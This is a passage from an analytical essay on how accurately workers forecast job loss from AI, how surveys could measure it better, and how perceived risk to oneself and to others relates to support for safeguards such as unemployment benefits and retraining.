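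People who start with an exaggerated figure for everyone and lower it for themselves end up in this position, like the bookkeepers in the earlier example. Without a comparable q, Hartley and colleagues' survey shows only that p is high compared with job losses so far.

### How accurate job-loss forecasts were before AI

Economists have asked workers about ordinary job loss for decades and can compare the answers with what happened next. Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that people who reported a higher risk of losing their jobs were more likely to lose them, even after controlling for demographic characteristics associated with job loss. Hendren also controlled for industry, occupation, pay and time in the job, and workers' answers still predicted job loss. Workers apparently know things about their own position that an insurer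 could not learn from a form.

Workers' forecasts of job loss were much too high on average. Hendren's data come from a long-running American study of people over 50 and their spouses. Dickerson and Green's *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity* (2009) used national household surveys that interview the same people every year.

| Sample | Period of forecast | Average stated risk | Actual job loss |
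|---|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly over 50 (Hendren) | 12 months | 15.7% | 3.1% |
| Germany, 1999–2005 (Dickerson and Green) | 2 years | 21.4% | 9.7% |
| Australia, 2001–2007 (Dickerson and Green) | 12 months | 10.1% | 4.9% |

The German and Australian workers overestimated their risk of losing their jobs about twofold, and the Americans about fivefold. Workers' answers also differed far more than their actual risks did. Among Hendren's workers with similar jobs, someone whose answer was 50 percentage points higher than another's was only about 4 points more likely to lose her job. Of the Germans who were certain they would lose their jobs within two years, 42% did.

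People who saw no risk of losing their jobs, however, underestimated it. Among Germans who put their chance of job loss at zero, 5.9% lost their jobs within two years. A workforce can therefore be too pessimistic on average and still include many people who are too confident. These may be the workers who most need to prepare for AI.

Some of the overestimation may come from how people answer rather than what they believe. Hendren points out that careless answers about rare events push the average up, so he treats the answers as noisy and possibly biased measures of belief. For about 5% of the Australians, the stated chances of being dismissed and of leaving voluntarily added up to more than 100%, although only one of these could happen.

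Dickerson and Green tested two other explanations. Workers who expect to be dismissed might resign first, which would make their forecasts look wrong, but Australians who expected dismissal were hardly more likely to quit. Workers might also lose their jobs later than they predicted. However, only another 1.9% of the Australians lost their jobs in the following year, and those who had most feared losing their jobs were no more likely to be among them. The economists concluded that workers really were too pessimistic. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), a paper from Australia's central bank, adds that workers overestimate job loss most during downturns.

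If workers exaggerate the risk from AI as much as these workers exaggerated ordinary job loss, an average answer of 20% would correspond to a true risk of between 4% and 10%. This is only a rough guide, because people have seen colleagues lose jobs for ordinary reasons all their working lives but have little experience of losing jobs to software. They could exaggerate that risk more, or even underestimate it.

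### Finding another job

Workers may be more optimistic about recovering from job loss than about avoiding it. Dickerson and Green compared the earlier expectations of Australians who lost their jobs with what happened. On average, these workers had put their chance of finding an equally good job at about two-thirds, but just under half had one the following year. The economists counted a job as equally good if it paid at least 90% of the old wage, and other definitions gave similar results. In Germany, fewer than half of those who had said it would be easy to find an equally good job did. Those who had thought it almost impossible were too pessimistic, since nearly one in five succeeded. The Australian central bank's paper also reports that unemployed people typically underestimate how long they will be out of work.

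These two errors can offset each other. A bookkeeper might put her chance of losing her job at 10% and expect to be out of work for two months if it happens, which is an expected loss of 0.2 months' pay. If her true risk is 5% but she would need six months to find work, her expected loss is actually 0.3 months' pay, so she underestimates it even though she overestimates her chance of losing her job.

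The second error could be especially serious with AI. A bookkeeper whose firm closes can apply to other firms, but if software has replaced her, other employers may be buying the same software. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since language models arrived, job-finding and job-switching rates have fallen more for American workers highly exposed to AI than for others. Even a worker who is right that she will probably keep her job may be wrong about how easily she could find another.

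### Exposure scores as a benchmark

Researchers can compare workers' forecasts with their occupations' exposure to AI without waiting for layoffs, but this can lead to the opposite conclusion from a comparison with actual job loss. German workers, for instance, underestimate how much of their work existing technology could do, so they look too optimistic by this measure, even if they overestimate their chance of dismissal. Exposure is not a probability of job loss, and researchers disagree on how much exposure there is.

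Researchers produce many exposure scores by giving an AI model descriptions of an occupation's tasks and asking it to judge how much AI could help with each. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) repeated the most widely used procedure with three leading models. All three rated the same tasks, but average exposure was 3.6 times as high with one model as with another, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

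In *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin gives results for GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Between 14% and 51% of occupations had "high direct exposure", depending on the model. The choice of model could therefore determine whether a bookkeeper who thinks her job is safe appears complacent or realistic.

The choice of model also changes estimates of what AI has done to employment. In Yin and colleagues' analysis of individual workers, the estimated effect was 2.4 times as large with one model's ratings as with another's. For counties, switching models changed the estimate from a significant loss of employment to a gain that was not statistically significant. Yin and colleagues present this as a complete reversal, but it is safer to say that the loss disappeared. Some of the disagreement may be reasonable, since a newer model's ratings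 may reflect more of the things AI can do, but in that case a score from 2023 is out of date as well as uncertain.

### Employment in exposed occupations

Payroll records up to June 2026 show no widespread displacement, but they show a growing employment shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment at the firms in the data grew about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

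Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group therefore stands at

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

of the level it would have reached by keeping pace, a shortfall of 19%. The figure was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they mainly use it to support their own work, employment was flat or rising.

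The most important finding for own-job forecasts is that employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss many more. AI may therefore have reduced employment in an occupation without making its workers' forecasts any more accurate. A junior programmer who gave herself a 25% chance of dismissal could see her team stop recruiting and still keep her job. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, puts unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, and thinks AI may be part of the reason.

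Other researchers doubt that AI caused the decline. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues date it to before the chatbot's release. They point to rising interest rates and a possible correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reviews further evidence on both sides. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Eckhardt and Goldschlag, using a national household survey, found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations than in others. Brookings judges the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

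Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging somewhat before ChatGPT. The shortfall shrinks when they allow for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Their sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, so it misses jobs that disappeared when a firm closed. They do not claim to have measured AI's causal effect. However, the shortfall remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. Interest rates could explain a fall in 2022, but they don't explain well why the shortfall was still widening in 2026, long after rates had peaked.

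By late 2026 there were also signs that the effects were spreading. In August, Goldman Sachs reported that they were limited to a narrow set of industries and workers. In October, according to Wilkins, it found them increasingly visible outside the technology sector, including in finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

### Forecasts that have not yet come due

This evidence cannot show that the 20% forecast is wrong, because the two-year forecast period is not over. In March 2026, Hartley and colleagues first asked workers who did not use AI for their forecasts, which therefore run until March 2028. The economists' data on job postings end in February 2025 and their data on layoffs end in November 2025, both before these workers made their forecasts. The economists say they cannot tell whether workers have foreseen displacement that is still to come or have misread their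 own experience of AI.

Past job losses are a less reliable guide to future ones because AI is improving quickly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI systems solved 4.4% of the problems on a software engineering benchmark in 2023 and 71.7% in 2024, and they have become far more capable since. A worker who used an AI agent in March 2026 was judging a different technology from the one employers had in 2023. Employers also take time to reorganise work around a new tool, so layoffs may lag well behind what the tool can do. The Brookings review notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data.

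The average forecast is still probably too high. For a fifth of workers to lose their jobs to AI by March 2028, displacement would have to speed up enormously, and workers overestimated even ordinary job loss in the American, German and Australian surveys. Individual workers' forecasts are harder to judge, especially those of the many who put their risk below 5%. To check them, researchers would have to ask the same people in 2028 whether they had lost their jobs and why.

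## What worker surveys can show about AI's effect on jobs

A survey can greatly overstate workers' risk of losing a job to AI and still miss most of an increase in that risk. This can happen because workers answer partly from what they see at their own workplace and partly from what they hear about others.

A claims handler at an insurance company might know which claims the firm's new software already settles, how many colleagues have left since the spring and whether anyone has replaced them. She wouldn't know next year's staffing budget, and her managers might not know it yet either. When a pollster asks how likely she is to lose her job to AI within a year, she combines what she knows with what she has read about AI and insurance, and picks a number. The pollster averages it with other workers' answers and publishes the result.

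Errors can enter at every step of surveying an insurance worker about AI's effect on jobs. A pollster who surveys only employed people would miss her if she had lost her job last month. If asked about insurance jobs in general, she would rely less on her own office and more on the news. If her employer dismissed her and called it a reorganisation, she might never learn whether software was the reason.

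The news a worker draws on when she answers a survey has changed much faster than most workplaces. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an index of how often articles in about 2,000 American newspapers mention both AI and the economy, and the index is many times higher than it was in 2022. Hardly any of those articles can have been about her employer, but they may still affect her answer.

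### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that workers' average answer depends on their true risk and on the news in this way:

stated risk = 0.6 × true risk + 8 percentage points

The 0.6 means workers notice only part of any change in their true risk, and the 8 points are the effect of alarming news. Both numbers are invented to show how the errors combine.

| True risk | Effect of news | Average answer |
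|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 points | 9.2% |
| 4% | 8 points | 10.4% |
| 2% | 10 points | 11.2% |

When the true risk is 2%, the average survey answer is more than four times as high. If that risk doubles to 4%, the average answer rises by only 1.2 points, or 13%. A run of bad headlines that adds 2 points to the effect of news would raise the answer by more than the doubling does, even if nobody's job had become less safe.

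A change of 1.2 points is also hard to detect. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible when many people say 0% and some say 50% or more, the difference between two surveys of 1,250 workers has a standard error of about 1 point. The pollster would probably report no significant change even if the risk had doubled that year.

Comparisons between occupations are more reliable. If claims handlers have a true risk of 7% and electricians 2%, and both groups follow the same news, their average answers will be 12.2% and 9.2%. The pollster will find a difference of 3 points instead of 5, but will rank the two occupations correctly. The ranking becomes less reliable if journalists write mostly about office work, because claims handlers may then add more than 8 points for the news and electricians may add fewer.

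### Asking workers what has already happened

News should have less influence on answers about the past, since people know whether they have lost a job. In the YouGov survey behind the 3% figure, Dixon asked 1,250 employed Americans whether they had lost a job "due to AI" since 2023, for instance because AI had automated its tasks (*How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*, 2026). About 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, such as labelling data for AI systems, and about 9% said they had received a promotion or advancement that they believed was related to AI. Dixon, who calls himself an AI pessimist, was surprised that so few reported losing a job.

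The difference between the 6% and the 3% does not show that AI has created more jobs than it has destroyed. Everyone in the sample had a job, so the survey could include anyone in a new AI-related job but excluded people who had lost a job to AI and not found another. The 6% also doesn't measure additional jobs, because an employer may have created a post for an AI compliance specialist and closed another one to pay for it.

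Even when a survey asks about the past, workers can hardly be certain, as Dixon acknowledges, whether AI caused them to lose a job or gain a new one. The claims handler whose employer told her about a reorganisation may answer "no" even if AI was the cause, while someone who lost her job in ordinary cost-cutting may answer "yes" after months of headlines about AI. Between 3% and 4% of respondents were unsure whether they had experienced these changes, about as many as reported losing a job.

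The three per cent figure also represents only about 38 of the 1,250 respondents. Even a random sample would have a margin of error of about one percentage point, and Dixon's respondents had volunteered for YouGov's online panel. His survey is good evidence that few people now in work remember losing a job to AI, but it can't provide a precise count, and it could only detect job losses after they had happened.

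### Workers and executives

Executives know more than their staff about hiring plans, so their forecasts are a useful comparison. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how AI had affected the firm's headcount over the past three years and how it would affect headcount over the next three. They put the same questions to about 3,000 American employees. Respondents chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. To calculate averages, the researchers counted a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%.

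American executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 1.2% over the next three years, while American employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5%. In their abstract, Yotzov and colleagues compare these employees with executives in all four countries, who expected a reduction of 0.7%. The comparison within the United States is fairer and shows a wider gap, of 1.7 percentage points rather than 1.2.

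The employees' optimism is surprising given how pessimistic workers are about jobs elsewhere. In the same month, December 2025, Bracha and colleagues found that 60% of workers expected AI to bring layoffs or reduce the number of workers in their industry. Perhaps people extend some of their confidence about their own job to their employer, and expect the layoffs to happen at other firms. Many of those who expected layoffs also expected AI to create jobs, so the two results may conflict less than they appear.

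Yotzov and colleagues compared about 40,000 of the one-year forecasts executives made for their firms' employment growth with what happened. If one executive forecast growth 10 points higher than another did, her firm grew about 4.7 points more on average. The economists call the forecasts accurate, and they do contain information, but the actual differences between firms were less than half as large as the executives had predicted.

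This record covers total employment, which a firm can count, but not AI's effect on employment, because nobody can observe how many people the firm would have employed without AI. Executives also change their minds. In early 2025, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years, but by the winter they expected a 1.4% reduction.

The results of executive surveys also depend on which firms take part and how much weight the large ones get. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that executives expected AI to reduce overall employment in the near term. Larger companies expected to cut staff, while smaller ones expected modest gains.

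Executives mostly plan to reduce employment without dismissing anyone. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the British executives who expected cuts how they would make them, and about two-thirds of the reduction was to come from hiring fewer people. British executives overall expected employment to fall by 1.4% over three years, so if the same share applies, existing employees leaving would account for a fall of about 0.5%. If the executives are right, a British worker is also right to think she is very unlikely to lose her job to AI, even though employment at firms like hers will fall by almost three times as much as her own risk would suggest.

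### Jobs that employers never filled

Surveys of employed people cannot detect a fall in hiring. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers. In an ordinary year, 15 leave and it hires 15 replacements. This year it has software that settles simple claims, so it hires only five and ends the year with 90 handlers, without having dismissed anyone. If a pollster asks all 90 whether they have lost a job to AI, they will correctly say no.

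The ten people whom the insurer would have hired can't report the loss either, even if the pollster finds them, because they never had the jobs and can't know that the jobs would have existed. Some will be unemployed or still studying. Others will have found different work, perhaps at lower pay, and will appear in the survey as employed people who have lost nothing to AI.

To find missing jobs, researchers have to compare actual employment with an estimate of what it would otherwise have been. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, did this in a November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if employment had continued along its path from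 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the 1.5 million missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the correction after heavy pandemic hiring may account for part of the shortfall. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued. If white-collar employment growth after 2019 would have been about two-thirds of a percentage point a year lower than before even without AI, there would be no shortfall.

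The estimate also depends on which jobs are counted. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an analysis by Gad Levanon, the institute's chief economist, gives a figure twice as large for a group of mostly office-based sectors. He points out that these sectors had almost returned to their pre-pandemic trend by late 2022 and then fell further and further behind it, which makes the pandemic a less convincing explanation. But Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) notes that the decline in office jobs began long before AI threatened to replace many workers.

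Job advertisements provide somewhat better evidence of a link with AI. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while it had hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This doesn't prove that AI was the cause either, but a general slowdown should have affected other industries too. Even if AI accounts for only a third of the 1.5 million missing jobs, survey questions about dismissal would miss half a million jobs.

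### Two long-running questions

For years, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's monthly survey of Americans has asked workers to give the chance that they will lose their job within 12 months. It has also asked respondents to give the chance that the national unemployment rate will be higher a year later. Neither question mentions AI.

Answers about people's own jobs were almost the same in two surveys ten years apart. investingLive's *Fed survey sees expected spending growth slip to the lowest on record* (2015) gives an average of 14.6% for September 2015, and MPA's *NY Fed survey signals rising inflation concerns, weaker job outlook* gives 14.9% for September 2025. FOX 5 New York's *As prices increase, Americans more pessimistic about finances, new survey shows* (2026) reports 15.1% for May 2026. The average had fallen to 13.8% by August.

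On average, U.S. households put the chance of higher national unemployment at 45.3% in October 2026, up from 41.1% in September 2025. That was the highest since April 2020, the start of the pandemic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Households Put 45.3% Odds on Rising Unemployment, Highest Since April 2020* (2026).

The two series sometimes move in opposite directions. According to the New York Fed's *Medium-Term Inflation Expectations Tick Down; Unemployment Expectations Deteriorate* (2026), the perceived chance of higher unemployment rose by 1.6 points to 44.4% in August 2026, while the perceived chance of losing one's own job fell by 0.4 points. This does not establish a trend of workers growing more afraid for others and less afraid for themselves, because both measures worsened in July and again in October. Derby (2026), in *NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless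 levels*, described workers' fear for their own jobs in October as still relatively low.

The difference between 44.4% and 13.8% is not the self-other gap, because the national question measures how sure people are that unemployment will rise, not how far they think it will rise. Someone who is certain that unemployment will rise from 4.1% to 4.3% should answer 100%, although her own risk has barely changed. People who expect a severe recession could therefore give the same answers as people who expect a slight slowdown.

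The question about people's own jobs is more useful as a check on surveys that do mention AI. An annual risk of 13.8% compounds to

1 − 0.862² = 26%

over two years, for job loss from all causes. Hartley and colleagues found that workers put their two-year risk from generative AI alone at 20%, or about three-quarters of that total. If workers really thought AI had added so much risk, their answers about job loss from all causes should be far higher than in 2015, when no one was losing a job to a chatbot. They are about the same.

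Workers might believe that other risks have fallen, and the two surveys recruited different people. A simpler explanation is that mentioning AI brings it to mind, so people rate losing a job to AI as more likely than they would if they were thinking about all the ways they could lose a job. Part of the 20% may therefore come from the wording of the question.

### Better survey designs

Pollsters could test this by asking for the total risk first. A worker would give her chance of losing her job for any reason within two years, and then say how much of that chance is due to AI. Someone who puts the total at 10% could not then put the risk from AI at 20%. Pollsters could ask half the sample this way and the other half only about AI, to see how much the wording adds to the reported risk from AI.

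Surveys should also ask respondents the same questions about comparable workers as about themselves. Both sets of questions should specify the same cause of job loss and the same time horizon, and ask for answers in percentages, so that researchers can apply the averaging test.

Researchers can check the forecasts only by following the same people over time and recording who loses a job. In the earlier example, they would find that claims handlers stated an average risk of 12.2% and 7% lost their jobs, while electricians stated 9.2% and 2% lost theirs. Dividing the 3-point difference in stated risk by the 5-point difference in losses gives the 0.6, and subtracting 0.6 times either group's losses from its stated risk gives the 8 points. The researchers could then correct a later average of 10.4% to (10.4 − 8) ÷ 0.6, or 4%.

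This correction works only while the effect of news stays the same. If that effect had risen from 8 points to 9.2, an average of 10.4% would mean a true risk of 2%, and the researchers would report a doubling that had not happened. They could estimate the effect of news with an information experiment, in which some respondents, chosen at random, read a recent article about AI layoffs before they answer. They would have to repeat the experiment regularly, because both the news and people's reactions to it change.

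The New York Fed's survey already follows individuals, but only for up to 12 months. A worker's last interview therefore comes too early to check even a one-year forecast she made in her first. A panel designed to check forecasts about AI would need to last longer, keep interviewing people after they lose their jobs, and include students and others who have not yet found a job.

Surveys can also ask people about those around them, an approach that has had some success in election forecasting. The economists David Rothschild and Justin Wolfers found in *Forecasting Elections* (2011) that asking Americans who they thought would win a presidential election gave better forecasts than asking how they would vote. The psychologist Mirta Galesic and colleagues found in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (2018) that asking people in the United States and France how their social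 contacts would vote also improved forecasts. Each respondent supplies information about several people, including some who would never answer a pollster.

A pollster could ask workers how many people were on their team a year ago, how many have since been dismissed, how many left by choice and how many of those the employer replaced. A claims handler, for example, can answer these from what she has seen. Unlike questions about her own job, they would cover former colleagues who are now unemployed and some of the hiring that didn't happen.

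The pollster must ask how many people the respondent knows who have lost a job to AI, not just whether they know any. As with the question about "at least one" coworker, many people could answer yes even if very few workers had lost their jobs.

Survey answers about other people are harder to check for jobs than for elections. Officials count the votes within days, so researchers soon learn which polling method was best. Nobody counts the jobs lost to AI, and a colleague may know even less than the dismissed worker about why she was dismissed. Pollsters can avoid some of this uncertainty by asking what happened to the person's tasks. If software now does them, AI probably played a part. If another employee does them, or no one does, the person may have lost the job for another reason.

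### Defensible uses today

Existing surveys are most reliable about what workers can see for themselves, such as whether they use AI, which tasks it has taken over and whether their employer replaces people who leave. The Boston Fed's check against Census data supports this, since workers' accounts of AI use broadly matched those of firms in the same industry.

Surveys can also be used to compare groups of workers who answered the same question at the same time, as long as the samples are large enough. If programmers report much more fear than nurses, the difference probably reflects something about the two occupations, even if both groups exaggerate. Comparisons over time are riskier, because changes in the answers may reflect changes in the news more than changes in the jobs. They are more convincing when fear rises in one occupation and not in others whose members follow the same news.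 Such a rise would be a good reason to check that occupation's payroll records and job postings for a fall in hiring.

General forecasts are good evidence of what the public believes. Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs. Politicians can treat this as a fact about voters, but it is no basis for estimating how many jobs will be lost, because Pew didn't ask respondents for a number. The 20% average from Hartley and colleagues is in units that an unemployment forecast could use, but it shouldn't go into one until researchers have checked such answers against what later happened to the respondents.

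## How the gap affects support for government safeguards

Workers who expect AI to take other people's jobs but not their own may see little reason to pay for protection against job loss. But they may still want it for the people they think are in danger. The gap's effect on support for safeguards therefore depends on whether workers think mainly of themselves or of others.

Suppose 100 workers vote on a scheme that would pay $20,000 to anyone who loses a job to AI. As in the earlier example, 80 of them run a 2% risk and 20 run a 42% risk, so about ten will lose their jobs. The scheme would cost $200,000, or $2,000 in tax from each worker. Each of the safer workers would get back $400 on average (2% of $20,000), and each of the others $8,400. If the workers consider only their own finances and don't much mind risk, they will reject the scheme by 80 votes to 20, even though they have all judged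 their risks correctly.

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) explain policy preferences with what they call the risk-insurance framework, in which technology changes how much risk people see to their own jobs, and people want insurance in proportion to that risk. Under this framework, workers who see little risk to their own jobs support safeguards less, whether or not they are right.

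The alternative is sociotropic concern, which means caring how others or the country will fare. One of the safer workers might accept an expected loss of $1,600 because her colleagues would lose their jobs through no fault of their own. She might also worry about what mass unemployment would do to the place where she lives. Haslberger and colleagues cite research finding that rich people in very unequal regions support redistribution more than rich people elsewhere because they fear crime. If people think this way, a worker who feels completely safe can still want strong safeguards, as long as she expects others to need them.

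Both motives can operate at once:

support = a × p + c × q + other influences

In this model, support for government safeguards rises by a for each percentage point of risk a worker sees to her own job, and by c for each point she sees to comparable workers' jobs. A bookkeeper might put her own risk at 10% and other bookkeepers' at 30%. If she raised her estimate of her own risk to 30%, her support would rise by 20a. If she instead lowered her estimate for other bookkeepers to 10%, her support would fall by 20c. Closing the gap could therefore raise or lower support, depending on which estimate changes.

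The answer may also depend on the kind of safeguard. Income support, such as unemployment benefits or a basic income (a regular payment to everyone), compensates people for lost earnings. Retraining prepares them for other work. Rules that slow or limit automation are meant to prevent the job losses. A worker close to retirement may want benefits but have no use for retraining, and someone who enjoys using AI may want help for those it displaces but oppose limits on it.

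### Fear for one's own job

In western Europe, workers who fear for their own jobs want higher unemployment benefits, but not more spending on education or on helping unemployed people back to work. For *Automation Risk, Social Policy Preferences, and Political Participation*, Kurer and Häusermann (2022) surveyed about 12,500 adults in eight countries in late 2018. They asked the 6,960 who had jobs how likely it was that a robot, new technology, smart software or AI would automate their job within ten years. The average answer was about 23%, and the median was 10%.

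Kurer and Häusermann also asked respondents which policies the government should expand, and had them divide 100 points among six areas of social policy, which forced them to choose. With both methods, respondents who thought their own jobs were more at risk showed more support for unemployment benefits. The relationship was small, about as strong as the one with age and weaker than the one with income. The researchers had thought that highly educated workers who felt at risk might prefer training, but these workers wanted benefits at least as much as less educated workers did.

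This is what the insurance account predicts for people who expect to need help soon. But only between 10% and 20% of workers in most of the countries saw at least an even chance that their job would be automated. Those who saw a higher risk were also slightly less likely to have voted in the last general election. Kurer and Häusermann conclude that this group is unlikely to have much political influence by itself, and suggest that worry about society may explain why automation gets much more attention than these numbers lead us to expect.

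In *The End of Work is Near, Isn't It?*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed 5,147 workers and jobseekers in the United States and Germany in early 2019. More than half expected automation to raise unemployment, and just over a quarter were concerned about becoming unemployed themselves. In a later version of the paper, *The End of Work Feels Near* (2023), they warn that the two questions covered different periods, so the difference does not measure the self-other gap. Still, the correlation between the two fears was below 0.1, so how worried people were about unemployment in general barely predicted how worried they were for themselves.

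The economists estimated how people's policy preferences varied with three fears together: higher unemployment, greater inequality and losing one's own job. Each fear was associated with more support for redistribution, help for the poor, unemployment benefits and programmes to get unemployed people into work, even among people with similar jobs and political views. In the United States, for example, people whose fear for their own job was one standard deviation higher wanted 0.14 standard deviations more redistribution. Both a and c therefore appear to be positive. However, these are correlations, and people who already favour a large welfare state may be more inclined to see a need for one.

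Fear for others did not make people more generous with their own money. Arntz and colleagues entered respondents in a lottery for $1,000 and asked how much of any prize they would give to charity. Respondents who feared for their own jobs promised more, while those who expected automation to raise unemployment promised less. Supporting a policy that everyone pays for is different from giving alone, but the result counts somewhat against the idea that people support safeguards out of concern for others.

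### An experiment with occupational risk figures

Researchers have to change people's fear for their own jobs to find out whether it causes support for safeguards. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, tried this in an information experiment with 4,284 American workers and jobseekers aged 24 to 54. They first asked respondents to estimate their own chance of losing their job, or failing to find one, because of automation, robots and AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%. Eighteen per cent of respondents saw no risk, and 38% put it above 50%.

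Golin and Rauh then showed a randomly chosen half of the respondents a figure for the risk in their occupation, next to their own estimate. They told half of this group that the figure came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and the other half that it was the opinion of people like them in similar jobs. The figure was bad news if it was higher than the respondent's estimate and good news if it was lower.

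The figures were the same under both descriptions. They were the average answers that workers in each occupation had given to the same question in a May 2020 survey, which economists at Oxford had analysed, and they did not measure anyone's actual risk. A respondent who received bad news had learned only that her peers were more worried than she was. The averages were also not very stable, since the correlation between those from 2020 and those from the new survey was only 0.35 across detailed occupations. Golin and Rauh needed information that would change people's beliefs, and they do not defend the figures as forecasts.

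Bad news increased support for redistribution. For each 100 percentage points by which the figure exceeded a respondent's own estimate, support rose by 0.22 standard deviations on an index that combined taxes, unemployment benefits, early retirement and basic income. (Golin and Rauh's text gives 0.34, but their table of estimates gives 0.22.) The effects on particular answers were clearest among people who received very bad news, meaning a figure at least 50 points above their own:

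| Outcome | News up to 50 points worse | News 50 to 100 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred average income tax rate | No clear change | Up 4 percentage points |
| Preferred basic income | Up 24 log points | Up 77 log points |
| Stated chance of joining or staying in a union | Up 2.8 percentage points | Up 9.3 percentage points |

Good news had no clear effect on these answers. However, support for public funding of adult training and of income support for the poor each rose by nearly 10 percentage points after very bad news and fell by about as much after very good news, although not all of these changes were statistically significant. Golin and Rauh detected no effect on people's own intentions to retrain or change occupation.

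A few people who accepted a token basic income instead of none could have contributed a lot to the rise of 77 log points. A rise that size would normally mean that a payment more than doubled, but the researchers used the logarithm of the amount plus one, which gives great weight to increases from zero. On this scale, an increase from nothing to $10 a month counts as 240 log points, and an increase from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as 69.

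Most self-other gaps are also much smaller than 100 points. If a bookkeeper learned that her occupation's risk was 20 points higher than she had estimated, we would expect, from the average relationship, her support for redistribution to rise by about 0.04 standard deviations and her preferred income tax rate by 0.4 percentage points. Receiving any figure, good or bad, raised support for redistribution by about 0.06 standard deviations, so for a gap of this size, being reminded of automation may matter as much as the news.

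These estimates could understate the effect of a real change in belief, because people may have moved their beliefs only part of the way towards the figure they saw. Respondents whose own estimates differed by 100 points differed by 0.87 standard deviations in their support for redistribution, about four times the effect of seeing a figure 100 points away from one's own estimate. Respondents may have doubted the figures they saw, or much of the correlation may have other causes, such as political outlook, which Golin and Rauh did not control for.

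A bigger difficulty is that the experiment could have changed workers' beliefs about both their own risk and other people's. A bookkeeper who reads that people in her occupation run a 40% risk may become more worried about herself, her colleagues or both. If she then wants higher unemployment benefits, it may be for her colleagues' sake. The experiment shows that beliefs about the risk in one's occupation affect policy preferences, but we can't tell from it how much of the effect comes from self-interest.

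### Warnings about AI in general

Warnings that AI will soon replace workers have had much less effect. In the March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults by Anil Menon and the political scientist Baobao Zhang, three of four randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the earlier dates generally increased neither concern about job loss nor support for a basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Together, the three warnings made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change their policy preferences.

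UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that respondents estimated separately when their own jobs and other people's would go, and that the warnings did not meaningfully change these estimates. Only the warning that gave 2060 as the date significantly increased worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable than a warning of imminent loss.

The experiment therefore shows that a warning may fail to persuade people, but it provides less evidence about what they would want if they were persuaded. It could also have missed modest effects. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and support for a policy would have to differ by 5 or 6 percentage points between two groups for the difference to be statistically significant.

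In three earlier studies, Zhang found that information changed what people believed about automation but not which policies they wanted. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) quotes her conclusion that raising awareness of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. Golin and Rauh, however, call her evidence on policy inconclusive.

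People who feel insecure at work may also blame something other than technology. *Misattributed Blame*, a paper on attitudes to globalisation, argues that people who lose out economically often mistake the cause and so demand policies that do little for them. A factory worker who feels insecure but blames imports, for example, may want tariffs. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that Zhang's participants kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs.

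Other people may see the threat clearly but prefer to stop it rather than be compensated for it. In a Spanish experiment by Gallego and colleagues, which Haslberger and colleagues describe, information about the risks of technology increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. If Gallego and colleagues had asked only about benefits, they would have missed this effect.

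### Support from people who feel safe

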